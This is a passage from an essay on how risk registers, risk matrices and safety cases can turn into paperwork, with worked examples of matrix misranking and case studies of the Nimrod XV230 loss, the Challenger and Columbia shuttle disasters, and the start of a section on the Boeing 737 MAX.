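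Power accepts much of this. He grants that checklists save lives in surgery and aviation, where people use them as they make decisions, although the same checklist may later serve as evidence in an investigation. By 2019 he was arguing that auditing is not inherently harmful, because it can make a neglected value visible. His example is the cost of patient care, an idea health economists had promoted but hospitals could not act on until accountants began to record it.

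### Does the theory explain too much?

These concessions make Power's account more plausible but harder to refute. Self-protection can explain why accountants would file too many reports, and also why GM's engineers left the word "defect" out of theirs. A critic can blame a disaster on paperwork that distracted people, or credit the absence of one to staff who managed the risk informally despite the paperwork.

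Vine (2020) describes how an early approach to risk at Heathrow's Terminal 2, a £2.5 billion project, emphasised keeping to organisational boundaries, which is one of the faults Power found in enterprise risk management. The terminal nevertheless opened on time and on budget. A supporter of Power could credit the everyday work of managing risk, which Vine also examines, but a sceptic could just as well count the project as evidence against Power.

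If Power is right that staff write mainly to protect themselves, reports on dangerous and safe systems should read much alike. It would count against him if readers could tell from the reports alone which systems later had accidents. His doubts about legal reform would look mistaken if a law protecting honest risk analyses quickly led staff to write more candidly.

Testing the claim about attention requires a comparison over time. A regulator could impose a reporting duty on some companies a year before others, then count how often findings about risk led each group to delay a launch or redesign a product. If the companies with the duty made more of these changes, and the changes dealt with real hazards, the duty would have directed attention towards risk. The gradual approval of German banks' models came close to such an experiment. But approval also let banks use their models to set their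 capital requirements, so the comparison can't separate the effect of outside scrutiny from the effect of the financial incentive.

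## What studies of risk registers, risk matrices and safety cases have found

Power offers little measured evidence that records draw attention away from hazards, but other researchers have looked more closely at three common records. A risk register is a list of an organisation's risks, each with a likelihood, a severity, an owner and a planned response. A risk matrix is a grid that combines likelihood and severity into one colour or score. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some AI developers now publish arguments in a similar form.

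### How a risk becomes a colour

Suppose an oil company's engineers meet the contractors and partners before drilling a section of a well to list what could go wrong. They think there is a 40% chance of a severe loss of drilling fluid into the surrounding rock, which would cost $1 million to $5 million. They look up both figures in the company's risk matrix, a table of probability and cost bands, and find the colour of the matching cell. Green means the risk is acceptable, yellow means the company should reduce it if possible, and red means the company must act. The engineers enter the colour in the risk register and move on to the next risk. The petroleum engineers' magazine JPT describes these steps in *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, its summary of a 2013 paper by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel.

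The engineers' original figures imply an expected loss of $400,000 to $2 million, but nobody can recover that range from the colour. Banding loses the most information about extreme risks, because the top band has no upper limit. On one scale that JPT describes, every loss above $20 million gets the top score of 6, so a $21 million loss scores the same as a $50 billion loss, which is roughly what the Macondo blowout cost BP.

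The scores in a risk matrix are only ranks. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, questions what it means to multiply a 3 for probability by a 2 for impact and get 6. The product means little, since a 3 need not be three times as likely as a 1. The score also doesn't show how certain the estimate was. A team that measured a 15% failure rate and a team that guessed "somewhere between 1% and 60%" may well enter the same number. Readers also can't add the entries up, so a register with fifty yellow risks doesn't show whether the total risk is tolerable.

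### A larger expected loss with a lower rating

A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that this can happen so often that managers would do better to choose at random. The argument works even for a matrix with four cells. Suppose a company considers losses of up to $100 million and divides its matrix at a 50% probability and a $50 million loss. It rates a risk "low" if both figures are in the lower half, "high" if both are in the upper half, and "medium" otherwise.

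| | Probability | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 35% | $40 million | Low | $14 million |
| Fire | 15% | $60 million | Medium | $9 million |

A manager with money to deal with only one of these would choose the fire, which has the smaller expected loss. This pair is not a freak. Both risks follow a rule under which worse losses are less likely. If *s* is the loss as a fraction of $100 million, the probability is 0.75 − *s*, and

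expected loss = s(0.75 − s)

The "low" cell covers values of *s* from 0.25 to 0.5. The expression equals 0.125 at both ends of that range, rises to about 0.141 in the middle, and is below 0.125 everywhere outside it. Every "low" risk that follows the rule therefore has an expected loss of at least $12.5 million, and every "medium" one has less. A manager who uses the matrix to pick the larger of a "low" and a "medium" risk will always pick the smaller one, which is worse than choosing at random.

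The example depends on severe losses being rarer than mild ones, but this pattern is common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) point out in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* that risk management itself produces it, because people work hardest to prevent the worst events.

Redrawing the grid can't remove the problem entirely. On a chart of probability against loss, risks with the same expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve, while the edges of the cells are vertical or horizontal. The curve must cross the edges, so equal risks end up in different cells. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains what Cox asks for instead. Every red risk should exceed every green one, a small change should not turn green straight into red, and the colours should be consistent at the two extremes. Only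 one colouring of a three-by-three grid meets all these conditions, with the left column and bottom row green, the top right corner red, and the other three cells yellow.

Even this grid ranks some larger risks below smaller ones. If the company divides each scale into equal thirds, a 30% chance of losing $100 million is green, with an expected loss of $30 million. A 35% chance of losing $35 million is yellow, with an expected loss of about $12 million.

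Many organisations use bands that increase tenfold, which suits rare events better. But a cell for a 0.1 to 1% chance of losing $1 million to $10 million then covers expected losses from $1,000 to $100,000. Vatanpour and colleagues tested such a matrix on 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were much rarer, as Cox's argument requires. The green category covered a thousandfold range of risk, but the matrix still correctly ranked its yellow risks above its green ones. The researchers found a misranking only after adding four data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that a matrix may inform decisions but should not drive them. The test was mild, since decades of work on blood safety had left few high risks that the matrix could misrank.

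A US military standard does worse in an example from Cox that Krisper retells. A one-ounce fuel leak that happens five times an hour probably gets a medium rating, while a ten-pound leak that happens once a week gets a high one, even though the one-ounce leaks release 52.5 pounds a week. Ten pounds leaking at once might be the greater fire hazard, but then the severity scale should reflect the danger of fire as well as the amount of fuel.

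### Rankings that depend on how people score

To learn how the oil industry uses risk matrices, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel searched a database of petroleum engineering papers and found 407 from 2000 onwards that mentioned them. They examined the 30 that both recommended and demonstrated a matrix, excluding papers that repeated an example. Most of these used colours inconsistently, so that some red cells stood for smaller risks than some yellow ones.

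Five of the 30 papers gave the worst risks the lowest scores, and the other 25 gave them the highest. This choice can change which risk ranks first. Suppose a company scores probability and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two. A severe loss of drilling fluid gets the middle score on both scales, for a total of 9. A blowout, an uncontrolled release of oil or gas, is in the least likely band and the most severe, so it totals 5 whichever way the scales run. The blowout therefore ranks first if low scores mark the worst risks, but second if high scores do.

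| | If 5 is worst | If 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid loss | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Blowout | 1 × 5 = 5 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Comes first | Fluid loss (higher score) | Blowout (lower score) |

Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that Bratvold found the same kind of reversal in a drilling example, where fluid losses took priority over preventing a blowout until he reversed the scale. When Thomas and colleagues widened or narrowed the bands, the order of the risks also changed under most of the scoring systems they tried. There is no accepted rule for how wide a band should be, and many engineers use the bands in their company's manual.

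These choices help anyone who wants a lower rating. Krisper gives an example from car safety, where engineers score a hazard partly by how often drivers are exposed to it. Under the standard, they can count either how often the situation arises or how much of the driving time it takes up, and the two can give very different scores. In a borderline case, an engineer can follow the standard and still pick the measure that moves a component from the strictest safety class to the one below, which halves the development work.

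Thomas and colleagues found no published study showing that risk matrices improve decisions. But they sampled only papers that recommend matrices, and companies may use better methods for their largest risks. A matrix can also help a group discuss what might go wrong, even if its rankings are inaccurate.

### Registers in use

How people use risk registers is harder to study than the arithmetic of risk scoring, and the evidence comes mostly from interviews and single companies. In *Deliberate ignorance in project risk management* (2010), Elmar Kutsch and Mark Hall asked managers of IT projects why they had set aside risks they knew about. Some managers thought a risk was off topic, some could not settle whether it was real, and some treated it as taboo. The taboo risks fit the premise that organisations penalise candour. Better scoring can't fix such omissions, because readers can't tell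 from the register that a risk is missing.

*With All The Good Intensions* is a case study of one company in a high-risk industry, which the researchers chose as a likely model of enterprise risk management. They found that the company's integrated system handled routine operating risks well, but that fast-changing new risks could stay hidden in it until they threatened the company's survival. This is close to what Power would predict, although one company that got into trouble is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

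Interviews in several other industries give a more favourable picture. For *Risk Management Unveiling and Taming Danger*, Grassin-Drake (2016) spoke to risk managers, executives and board members in fields including banking, pharmaceuticals, retailing and education. They described routine scoring, tracking and reporting of the kind Power criticises. But when they looked for new risks, they used unscripted discussions to question what colleagues took for granted. They regarded this practice, which Grassin-Drake calls "creative challenge", as the substance of their job. People who manage risk for a living have reason to describe their work this way, but if these accounts are accurate, the same person can do both paperwork and real inquiry, and the register may only record thinking that happened elsewhere.

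Interviews can't show what share of entries go stale, or how many decisions would have gone differently without a register. To find out, a researcher could compare dated copies of a register with the minutes of the meetings where managers made decisions. An entry left unchanged for a year while the project changed a great deal would be a sign of decay.

### Safety work that cannot change a belief

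Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander named a related problem, probative blindness, in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017). It occurs when a safety activity increases or maintains people's confidence that a system is safe, even though the activity could provide little evidence either way.

Suppose one system in ten has a serious flaw, and a review passes 98% of sound systems and 95% of flawed ones. A pass then lowers the chance of a flaw only from 10% to 9.7%. If the review passed only 20% of flawed systems, a pass would lower the chance to 2.2%. Both reviews may take a week, produce a signed report and leave attendees equally reassured, but only the second could give executives a good reason to change their plans. An outsider needs to know how often each review has rejected systems that turned out to be flawed to tell the two apart.

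Many audits also check documents, so they may not expose empty reviews. In *Audit masquerade*, Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae studied the corrective actions that follow safety audits and found that most changed paperwork without addressing the hazards themselves. Some paperwork does need correcting, since a wrong telephone number in an emergency plan could lead to deaths. But if auditors mostly find faults in documents, managers will learn to maintain the documents.

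Railway inspectors had made the same complaint two decades earlier, at the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash in London. One former inspector testified that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" when they should have checked what was actually happening, and that they seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Haddon-Cave (2017) quotes this testimony in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* because he had found the same fault in the safety cases for British military aircraft.

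### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft XV230 was flying over Helmand Province, Afghanistan, in support of NATO and Afghan troops. It had just refuelled in mid-air when the crew received warnings of fire and smoke. They sent a mayday call and turned towards Kandahar airfield. The fire was in a part of the fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. About six minutes after the first warning, the pilot of another aircraft saw XV230 explode. All 14 people on board died.

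A military board of inquiry concluded that leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe. The pipe dated from about 1969, and the manufacturer had added another hot pipe in about 1979 and permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. So the danger had existed for many years when the Ministry of Defence commissioned a safety case that should have found it.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave then investigated the wider causes on the government's behalf and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how three organisations produced the safety case. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005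 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation for further work. One of these was Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot pipe. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The project team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

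A duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the safety case was still under way, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". He found that the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The air force staff who flew and maintained the Nimrods did not help write the safety case, and few knew it existed. The part of the ministry that supported the aircraft was also trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and *The Nimrod Review* blames this pressure for distracting people from airworthiness.

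Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230, so Nimrod is poor evidence that safety cases are useless. A rating of "intolerable" would presumably have forced the ministry to modify or ground the aircraft. But the people writing the safety case had settled on the answer before they began, and nobody did the work that might have changed it. A careful reader of the reports could have found that 40% of the hazards were still open.

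Haddon-Cave reported similar faults across military safety cases. Consultants wrote long documents about aircraft they had perhaps never seen, partly to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. In some consulting firms, secretaries had prepared the safety case. But an inquiry into one crash can't establish how many equally poor safety cases covered aircraft that never crashed.

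### The case for keeping safety cases

Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases, which he later called "invaluable", but renaming them "risk cases", because people who set out to argue that an aircraft is safe tend to look for reasons why it is. He shared the concerns of the computer scientists John McDermid and Tim Kelly, who wanted the cases to argue that "the risks are controlled" and to state clearly where they are not.

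Haddon-Cave also proposed that the armed forces and their regulator write risk cases themselves, with a major role for front-line crews and maintenance staff. Each type of aircraft would have a single risk register and one concise risk case, kept up to date throughout its life. The documents would be short and easy to understand, and the effort put into them would be in proportion to the danger. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), Haddon-Cave says that the government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. The ministry also created an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, which DE&S's *Remembering Nimrod XV230* counts among the most significant results of the review. However, DE&S is part of the ministry, so it has an interest in judging the reforms favourably.

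These proposals address the fourth premise in the case for decay, that outsiders reward the document. If the people who fly an aircraft help to write its risk case, at least some of its readers have a personal interest in whether it is true. They also know things that a consultant doesn't, such as which couplings leak. But an organisation loses some independence when it writes its own case, so it still needs someone whose job is to attack the argument. Kelly lists the lack of such people among seven common traps, and he thinks the biggest trap is believing that the aim is to produce a document.

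Supporters also point to the offshore oil industry, which adopted safety cases after a fire and explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, writes that the North Sea's recurring major accidents have ceased since then. He attributes this to safety cases, which let operators fit precautions to their own installation, whereas a uniform rule can make a particular site less safe. The timing suggests that safety cases helped, but Piper Alpha also led to a new regulator and new equipment, so they can't be given all the credit. *Safety Cases*, a paper on the state of the evidence, leaves open which research methods could show whether safety cases work, and under what circumstances.

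Safety cases tend to grow long, even in industries that value them. Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation* puts offshore safety cases at 400 to 800 pages and says very few of the workers they protect will ever read one. British nuclear regulation has a similar problem. Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, as quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, recommended that safety cases go back to being documents for the operators' own use, "not a paper exercise for regulatory approval".

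Haddon-Cave had made much the same complaint about the armed forces 16 years earlier. The nuclear regulator has since replaced two of its guides for inspectors with one (ONR, *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, 2026). Shorter guidance removes one reason to write a long safety case, but an operator that fears rejection still has a reason to include everything.

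## Challenger: two estimates a thousandfold apart in one organisation

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. As with Nimrod, the fault was already on file, since NASA, the US space agency, had formally listed the joint that failed as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA staff's estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 flights to 1 in 100,000. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), the physicist Richard Feynman reported that the higher risk estimates came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. He wrote this as an appendix to the report of the presidential commission on the accident, usually called the Rogers Commission.

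### The joint and its rubber rings

Challenger was lost because the seals in one joint of its right-hand booster rocket failed, according to *The Cause of the Accident*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. The shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, each a stack of steel cases made by the contractor Morton Thiokol. The edge of one case fitted into a groove in the next, and two rubber O-rings ran around every joint to keep the burning gas inside. Putty shielded the rings from the heat. At ignition, the pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap and seal it, with the second ring as a backup.

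Another chapter of the Commission's report, *An Accident Rooted in History*, traces the problem back to a 1977 test. Engineers filled a case with water at high pressure and found that the joint opened slightly when it should have closed, so the second ring could lose contact with the metal. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was in charge of the boosters, called the design unacceptable, but Thiokol disagreed and NASA kept it.

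Cold made matters worse because it stiffens rubber. In 1985, Thiokol squeezed an O-ring between metal plates, then moved the plates apart to mimic a joint opening. At 100°F (38°C), the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F (24°C), it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F (10°C), it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. In a real booster, the second ring had well under a second to seal.

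### Where the two figures came from

Past rocket flights supported the engineers' figure. NASA's range safety officer had counted nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, and 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100. Since the shuttle had two boosters, even a rate of 1 in 100 for each would mean about a 1 in 50 chance of a booster failure per flight.

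Management's figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one. A 1985 NASA safety analysis argued that because the shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

Analysts who tried to calculate the risk had to start from the same optimistic assumptions. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, write that NASA required analysts to treat its experts' opinions as data. Those experts put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight without any formal analysis. In another case, a contractor found a historical failure rate of about 1 in 40, but the NASA office paying for the study decided to assume 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. Jones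 (2019), in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering*, recounts that an Air Force review then found "no quantitative justification at all" for the assigned risk levels. Contrary to the third premise in the case for decay, outsiders could detect the distortion because they had thousands of earlier rockets to compare against, but the review did not change management's view.

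The estimates for the shuttle's main engines, which burned liquid fuel, varied just as widely. Feynman collected four.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Engineers also disagreed among themselves, and the manufacturer's were some 30 times more optimistic than Marshall's. Feynman made his own rough estimate. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess amounted to at least one surprise in 500 engine-missions.

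The shuttle's record of successful flights could hardly settle the argument. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79% if the risk was 1 in 100, and almost 100% if it was 1 in 100,000, so the 24 flights before Challenger favoured management's estimate by only about 1.3 to 1. The loss of the 25th favoured the engineers' estimate by 1,000 to 1. NASA could have learned more from near misses, without a disaster. As Feynman pointed out, a system with a fairly high risk has problems and near failures within a reasonable number of flights, and the shuttle had already had many.

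### Why NASA had stopped calculating

Early in the Apollo programme, NASA used probabilistic risk assessment, which computes the chance of an accident from the chances of the failures leading to it. One assessment put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent". According to *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (Jones, 2021), the head of NASA felt that "the numbers could do irreparable harm" and ended the work.

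But the numbers were also wrong. Paté-Cornell and Dillon explain that the analysts had used cautious failure rates for each subsystem instead of average ones, and the overestimates compounded. Suppose a mission needs 300 parts to work, and each really fails 0.1% of the time. The chance of success is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%. If an analyst enters 1% for each part to be on the safe side, the calculated chance of success is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%. When Apollo succeeded, its managers concluded that such calculations were worthless.

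NASA relied on qualitative lists instead. Engineers used failure modes and effects analysis to examine how each shuttle part could fail and what would follow. They put the most dangerous parts on a Critical Items List. "Criticality 1" meant that a part's failure could destroy the vehicle and crew, and "1R" meant the same for a part with a backup. By the time of the accident there were 2,369 critical items, and the list did not show which were likely to fail. An extremely reliable part without a backup could rank above a pair of unreliable parts with a shared weakness.

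Jones, who works at NASA, calls the end of risk analysis the ultimate cause of the Challenger accident, because it allowed engineers to design a shuttle that placed the crew beside the rockets and gave them no escape system. This is hard to establish, since NASA was also desperate to keep the shuttle cheap enough for Congress to fund, and it might have treated a realistic risk estimate the same way it treated Apollo's. But without an estimate, nobody had to justify those design choices against a stated level of risk.

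### How the joint's entry lost its force

In December 1982, Marshall changed the joint's rating on the Critical Items List from 1R to 1, acknowledging that the second ring was not a dependable backup. The programme's rules required a backup for such parts, but NASA headquarters waived the requirement in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several Thiokol and Marshall documents still described the joint as 1R long afterwards.

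In mid-1985, engineers discovered that the first of two rings in a different joint, at the booster's nozzle, had never sealed during an April flight, and that gas had eroded the second. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which formally required the problem to be resolved or explained before another flight. He then waived it for each of the next six flights and then for Challenger's final flight. The senior officials responsible for that launch did not know the constraint existed.

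That December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Thiokol's Brian Russell listed 17 reasons for closing this one, although his team was still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked him why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, someone entered "problem is considered closed" in Marshall's tracking system. Mulloy testified that the entry was a mistake, but it kept the constraint from coming up as an open item in Challenger's readiness review.

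The launch constraint is a clearer case of decay than management's 1 in 100,000, which was probably never an honest estimate. The constraint began as a response to real evidence and was supposed to stop launches. Within seven months it had become a form that staff completed before each flight, and it had no effect on whether the shuttle flew.

### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at launch the next morning would be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest previous launch, a year earlier, had been at 53°F (12°C). On that flight, hot gas had blown past the first ring in two of the main joints and turned the grease behind it jet black.

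Engineers and managers in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed this by telephone that evening. *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, the Commission's chapter on the decision, reproduces their testimony. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. Marshall's managers asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern. He testified that he "couldn't quantify it" but told them that conditions were moving "away from goodness". Someone objected that a launch at 75°F had also left soot behind a ring.

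George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it, and that NASA might have to wait until April to launch.

Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued again for delay, using photographs and a sketch of the joint, until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers then decided to recommend launching.

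Lund later explained that in every earlier review, Thiokol had needed to show that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol could not. Feynman showed why this was difficult when he questioned Boisjoly. Five of the joints held the next morning, so a "proof" that the cold would make the joints fail would have been wrong about most of them. A probability is the natural way to express such a danger, but when the default is to launch unless someone proves that the seals will fail, even a 1 in 8 chance of disaster is not a reason to stop.

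No safety specialist took part. *The Silent Safety Program*, a further chapter, notes that nobody thought to invite one.

### The flights left out of the comparison

The people on the call had data that would have supported Boisjoly, but they looked at only part of it. They compared temperatures for the flights with damaged rings. Those temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern, so temperature seemed not to matter. They left out the flights without damage, almost all of which had been warm.

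| Temperature of the joint | Flights | Flights with damage in the main joints |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 4 |

Anyone on the call could have made this table by hand. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300.

In 1989, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a fuller analysis, which the University of Waterloo has used to teach students the danger of judging a trend from part of the data. They used only the 23 earlier flights from which NASA had recovered the boosters. Their method, logistic regression, assumes that the log-odds of damage change in a straight line with temperature. If *p* is the chance that a given joint is damaged at temperature *t*, in degrees Fahrenheit, the best fit is approximately

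ln(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156t

The joints were at about 31°F (−1°C) when Challenger took off. At that temperature *p*, the probability of damage to each joint, is 82%, so one would expect damage in about five of the six main joints. At 60°F (16°C) *p* is 14%, or less than one joint in six.

Earlier flights had survived ring damage, so the statisticians also estimated how often gas would get past a damaged first ring and the second ring would then fail. They concluded that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F, so waiting for a warmer day would have removed most of the risk.

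The 13% depends on extending the line 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight and on sparse evidence about the second ring. The analysis was also done after the accident, when the outcome was known. But an estimate one-tenth as large would still have been more than a thousand times management's figure, and the direction of the temperature effect was never in much doubt. NASA could have used its own records to produce the number that Boisjoly was asked for and could not give.

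### Rules followed or rules bent

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that over several years the managers and their engineers came to treat damage to the rings as normal because no disaster had followed. She called this the normalisation of deviance, and argued that the managers had not knowingly gambled with lives. In her account, people mostly followed NASA's rules, and the rules helped make a bad decision look routine. Jones, summarising her work, adds that NASA had developed a "culture of production" that valued efficiency and obedience over solving problems.

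Much of the evidence from before 1986 supports her. When gas ate a third of the way to the depth at which a ring would fail, officials openly claimed "a safety factor of three" in formal reviews, and Thiokol's engineers often agreed. The designers had expected no damage to the rings, and Feynman compared the claim to finding a safety factor in a bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through, when the beam was not supposed to crack. In August 1985, a joint briefing by Thiokol and Marshall called the seals a critical problem and still concluded that it was safe to fly. Even Boisjoly had been comfortable flying under normal conditions.

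The same thing happened with the main engines, which different people managed, so a single reckless manager cannot explain both cases. Originally, an engine could fly for only half as long as two test engines had run without failure. After turbine blades cracked in tests, staff set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the time at which they had first found a crack. Later they counted only broken blades, not cracks, as failures.

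The evidence from the night before the launch fits Vaughan's account less well. The Commission found that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". Boisjoly had warned in July that NASA might give the contract to a competitor. At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, to say that bad weather might prevent ships from recovering the boosters. He did not mention the two-hour argument about whether the boosters would work. Aldrich and three other senior officials later testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

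Marshall had also broken NASA's requirement to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level. Mulloy maintained that the O-ring dispute was an issue for his own level and that no launch rule had been broken. The claim about launch rules was technically true, because no rule set a minimum temperature for the joint. Hardy testified that the discussion was much like earlier ones and that anyone could speak. Mason said the pressure from Marshall had made little difference to him. These men had strong reasons to say so, but we would also expect such accounts if the danger had come to seem ordinary.

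Normalisation explains well why a damaged seal was not treated as an emergency by 1986, but it does not explain why Marshall's managers put the burden of proof on those who recommended waiting. The launch schedule and Thiokol's dependence on NASA as a customer explain that better. Neither process was inevitable, since Feynman found that standards had not slipped in the group that checked the shuttle's flight software. There, a separate team tested every change as a hostile customer would and treated any error as serious. But managers were already suggesting that NASA cut back those tests because they had found so few errors.

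### What NASA later thought the risk had been

The accident made NASA more willing to calculate risk, partly because of outside pressure. The agency had to pay for an independent assessment before it could launch the Galileo probe, which carried plutonium. That assessment put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 78. The 1985 analysis, in which success was "necessarily" almost certain, was also about launching plutonium. In this case an outside demand for a document produced a far more honest estimate, probably because the analysts were independent and NASA had just lost a shuttle.

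By 2011, NASA had 30 years of flights and a detailed model of the shuttle, and used them to estimate the risk of past flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk had not fallen appreciably over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and that it fell substantially only after the disasters. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports that the estimate for the first flight was 1 in 12, so even the engineers' 1 in 100 had been about eight times too low. The true figure may have been somewhat below 1 in 12, since at that rate NASA would have had only a 12% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely.

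Benjamin and colleagues also asked what a thorough assessment would have found just before Challenger, without the knowledge gained from the accidents. They concluded that it would have understated the risk about fivefold, giving about 1 in 60 if the real risk was still near 1 in 12. That error is large but much smaller than management's, and an estimate of 1 in 60 might well have changed the decision to put a schoolteacher on board.

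### Columbia

On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing another seven people. Insulating foam had fallen from the external fuel tank during launch and punctured the front edge of a wing. Foam had hit shuttles many times before, and the investigators blamed, among other things, "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices". In their view, NASA had not fixed the institutional causes of the Challenger accident.

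By then, NASA had been commissioning risk assessments for more than a decade. The National Academy of Engineering's *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* (2004) describes one that began in 1988, after astronauts and the head of the mission safety office raised concerns about the shuttle's heat-shield tiles. The study attributed about a tenth of the total risk to the tiles on the shuttle's underside and found that 15% of these tiles carried 85% of that risk, so inspectors knew where to look. It also identified debris from the external tank's insulation as a danger. Paté-Cornell and Dillon repeated the warning two years before the Columbia accident and pointed out that separate NASA centres managed the tank and the tiles. The foam that destroyed Columbia hit a carbon panel rather than a tile, so the study had identified the source of the danger but not the exact place the debris would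 hit.

NASA's official risk estimate also fell while the real risk rose. In the late 1990s, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, to comply with a government directive. More debris then struck the shuttle, which raised the total risk by about 80% in the later reconstruction. Yet a 1998 assessment put the risk at 1 in 234, the lowest estimate since Challenger. *NASA Puts Shuttle Mission's Risk at 1 in 100* (Broad, 2005) reported that, before the first flight after the Columbia accident, in 2005, NASA put the risk at about 1 in 100, more than twice its estimate from before the accident.

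By 2003, NASA was therefore regularly quantifying risk, and managers used the results to compare possible upgrades. The results had much less influence on whether to keep flying while foam was falling off the tank. Their influence on flight decisions seems to have grown later. *Use of PRA in Shuttle Decision Making Process*, a NASA presentation, describes managers consulting the risk model in readiness reviews, during flights, and when deciding whether to send a crew to the Hubble telescope. NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, after 135 flights and two losses. Jones attributes the retirement to the shuttle's high risk, which by then NASA openly put at roughly 1 in 100.

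## Boeing 737 MAX: a numerical safety standard that was met on paper

NASA's managers could put the shuttle's risk at 1 in 100,000 without calculating it, but aircraft manufacturers must show the regulator that dangerous failures are rarer than a stated limit before an airliner can carry passengers. In March 2017, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted that Boeing had shown this for the 737 MAX. By the end of March 2019, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved a type of software failure that Boeing had analysed and judged acceptable.

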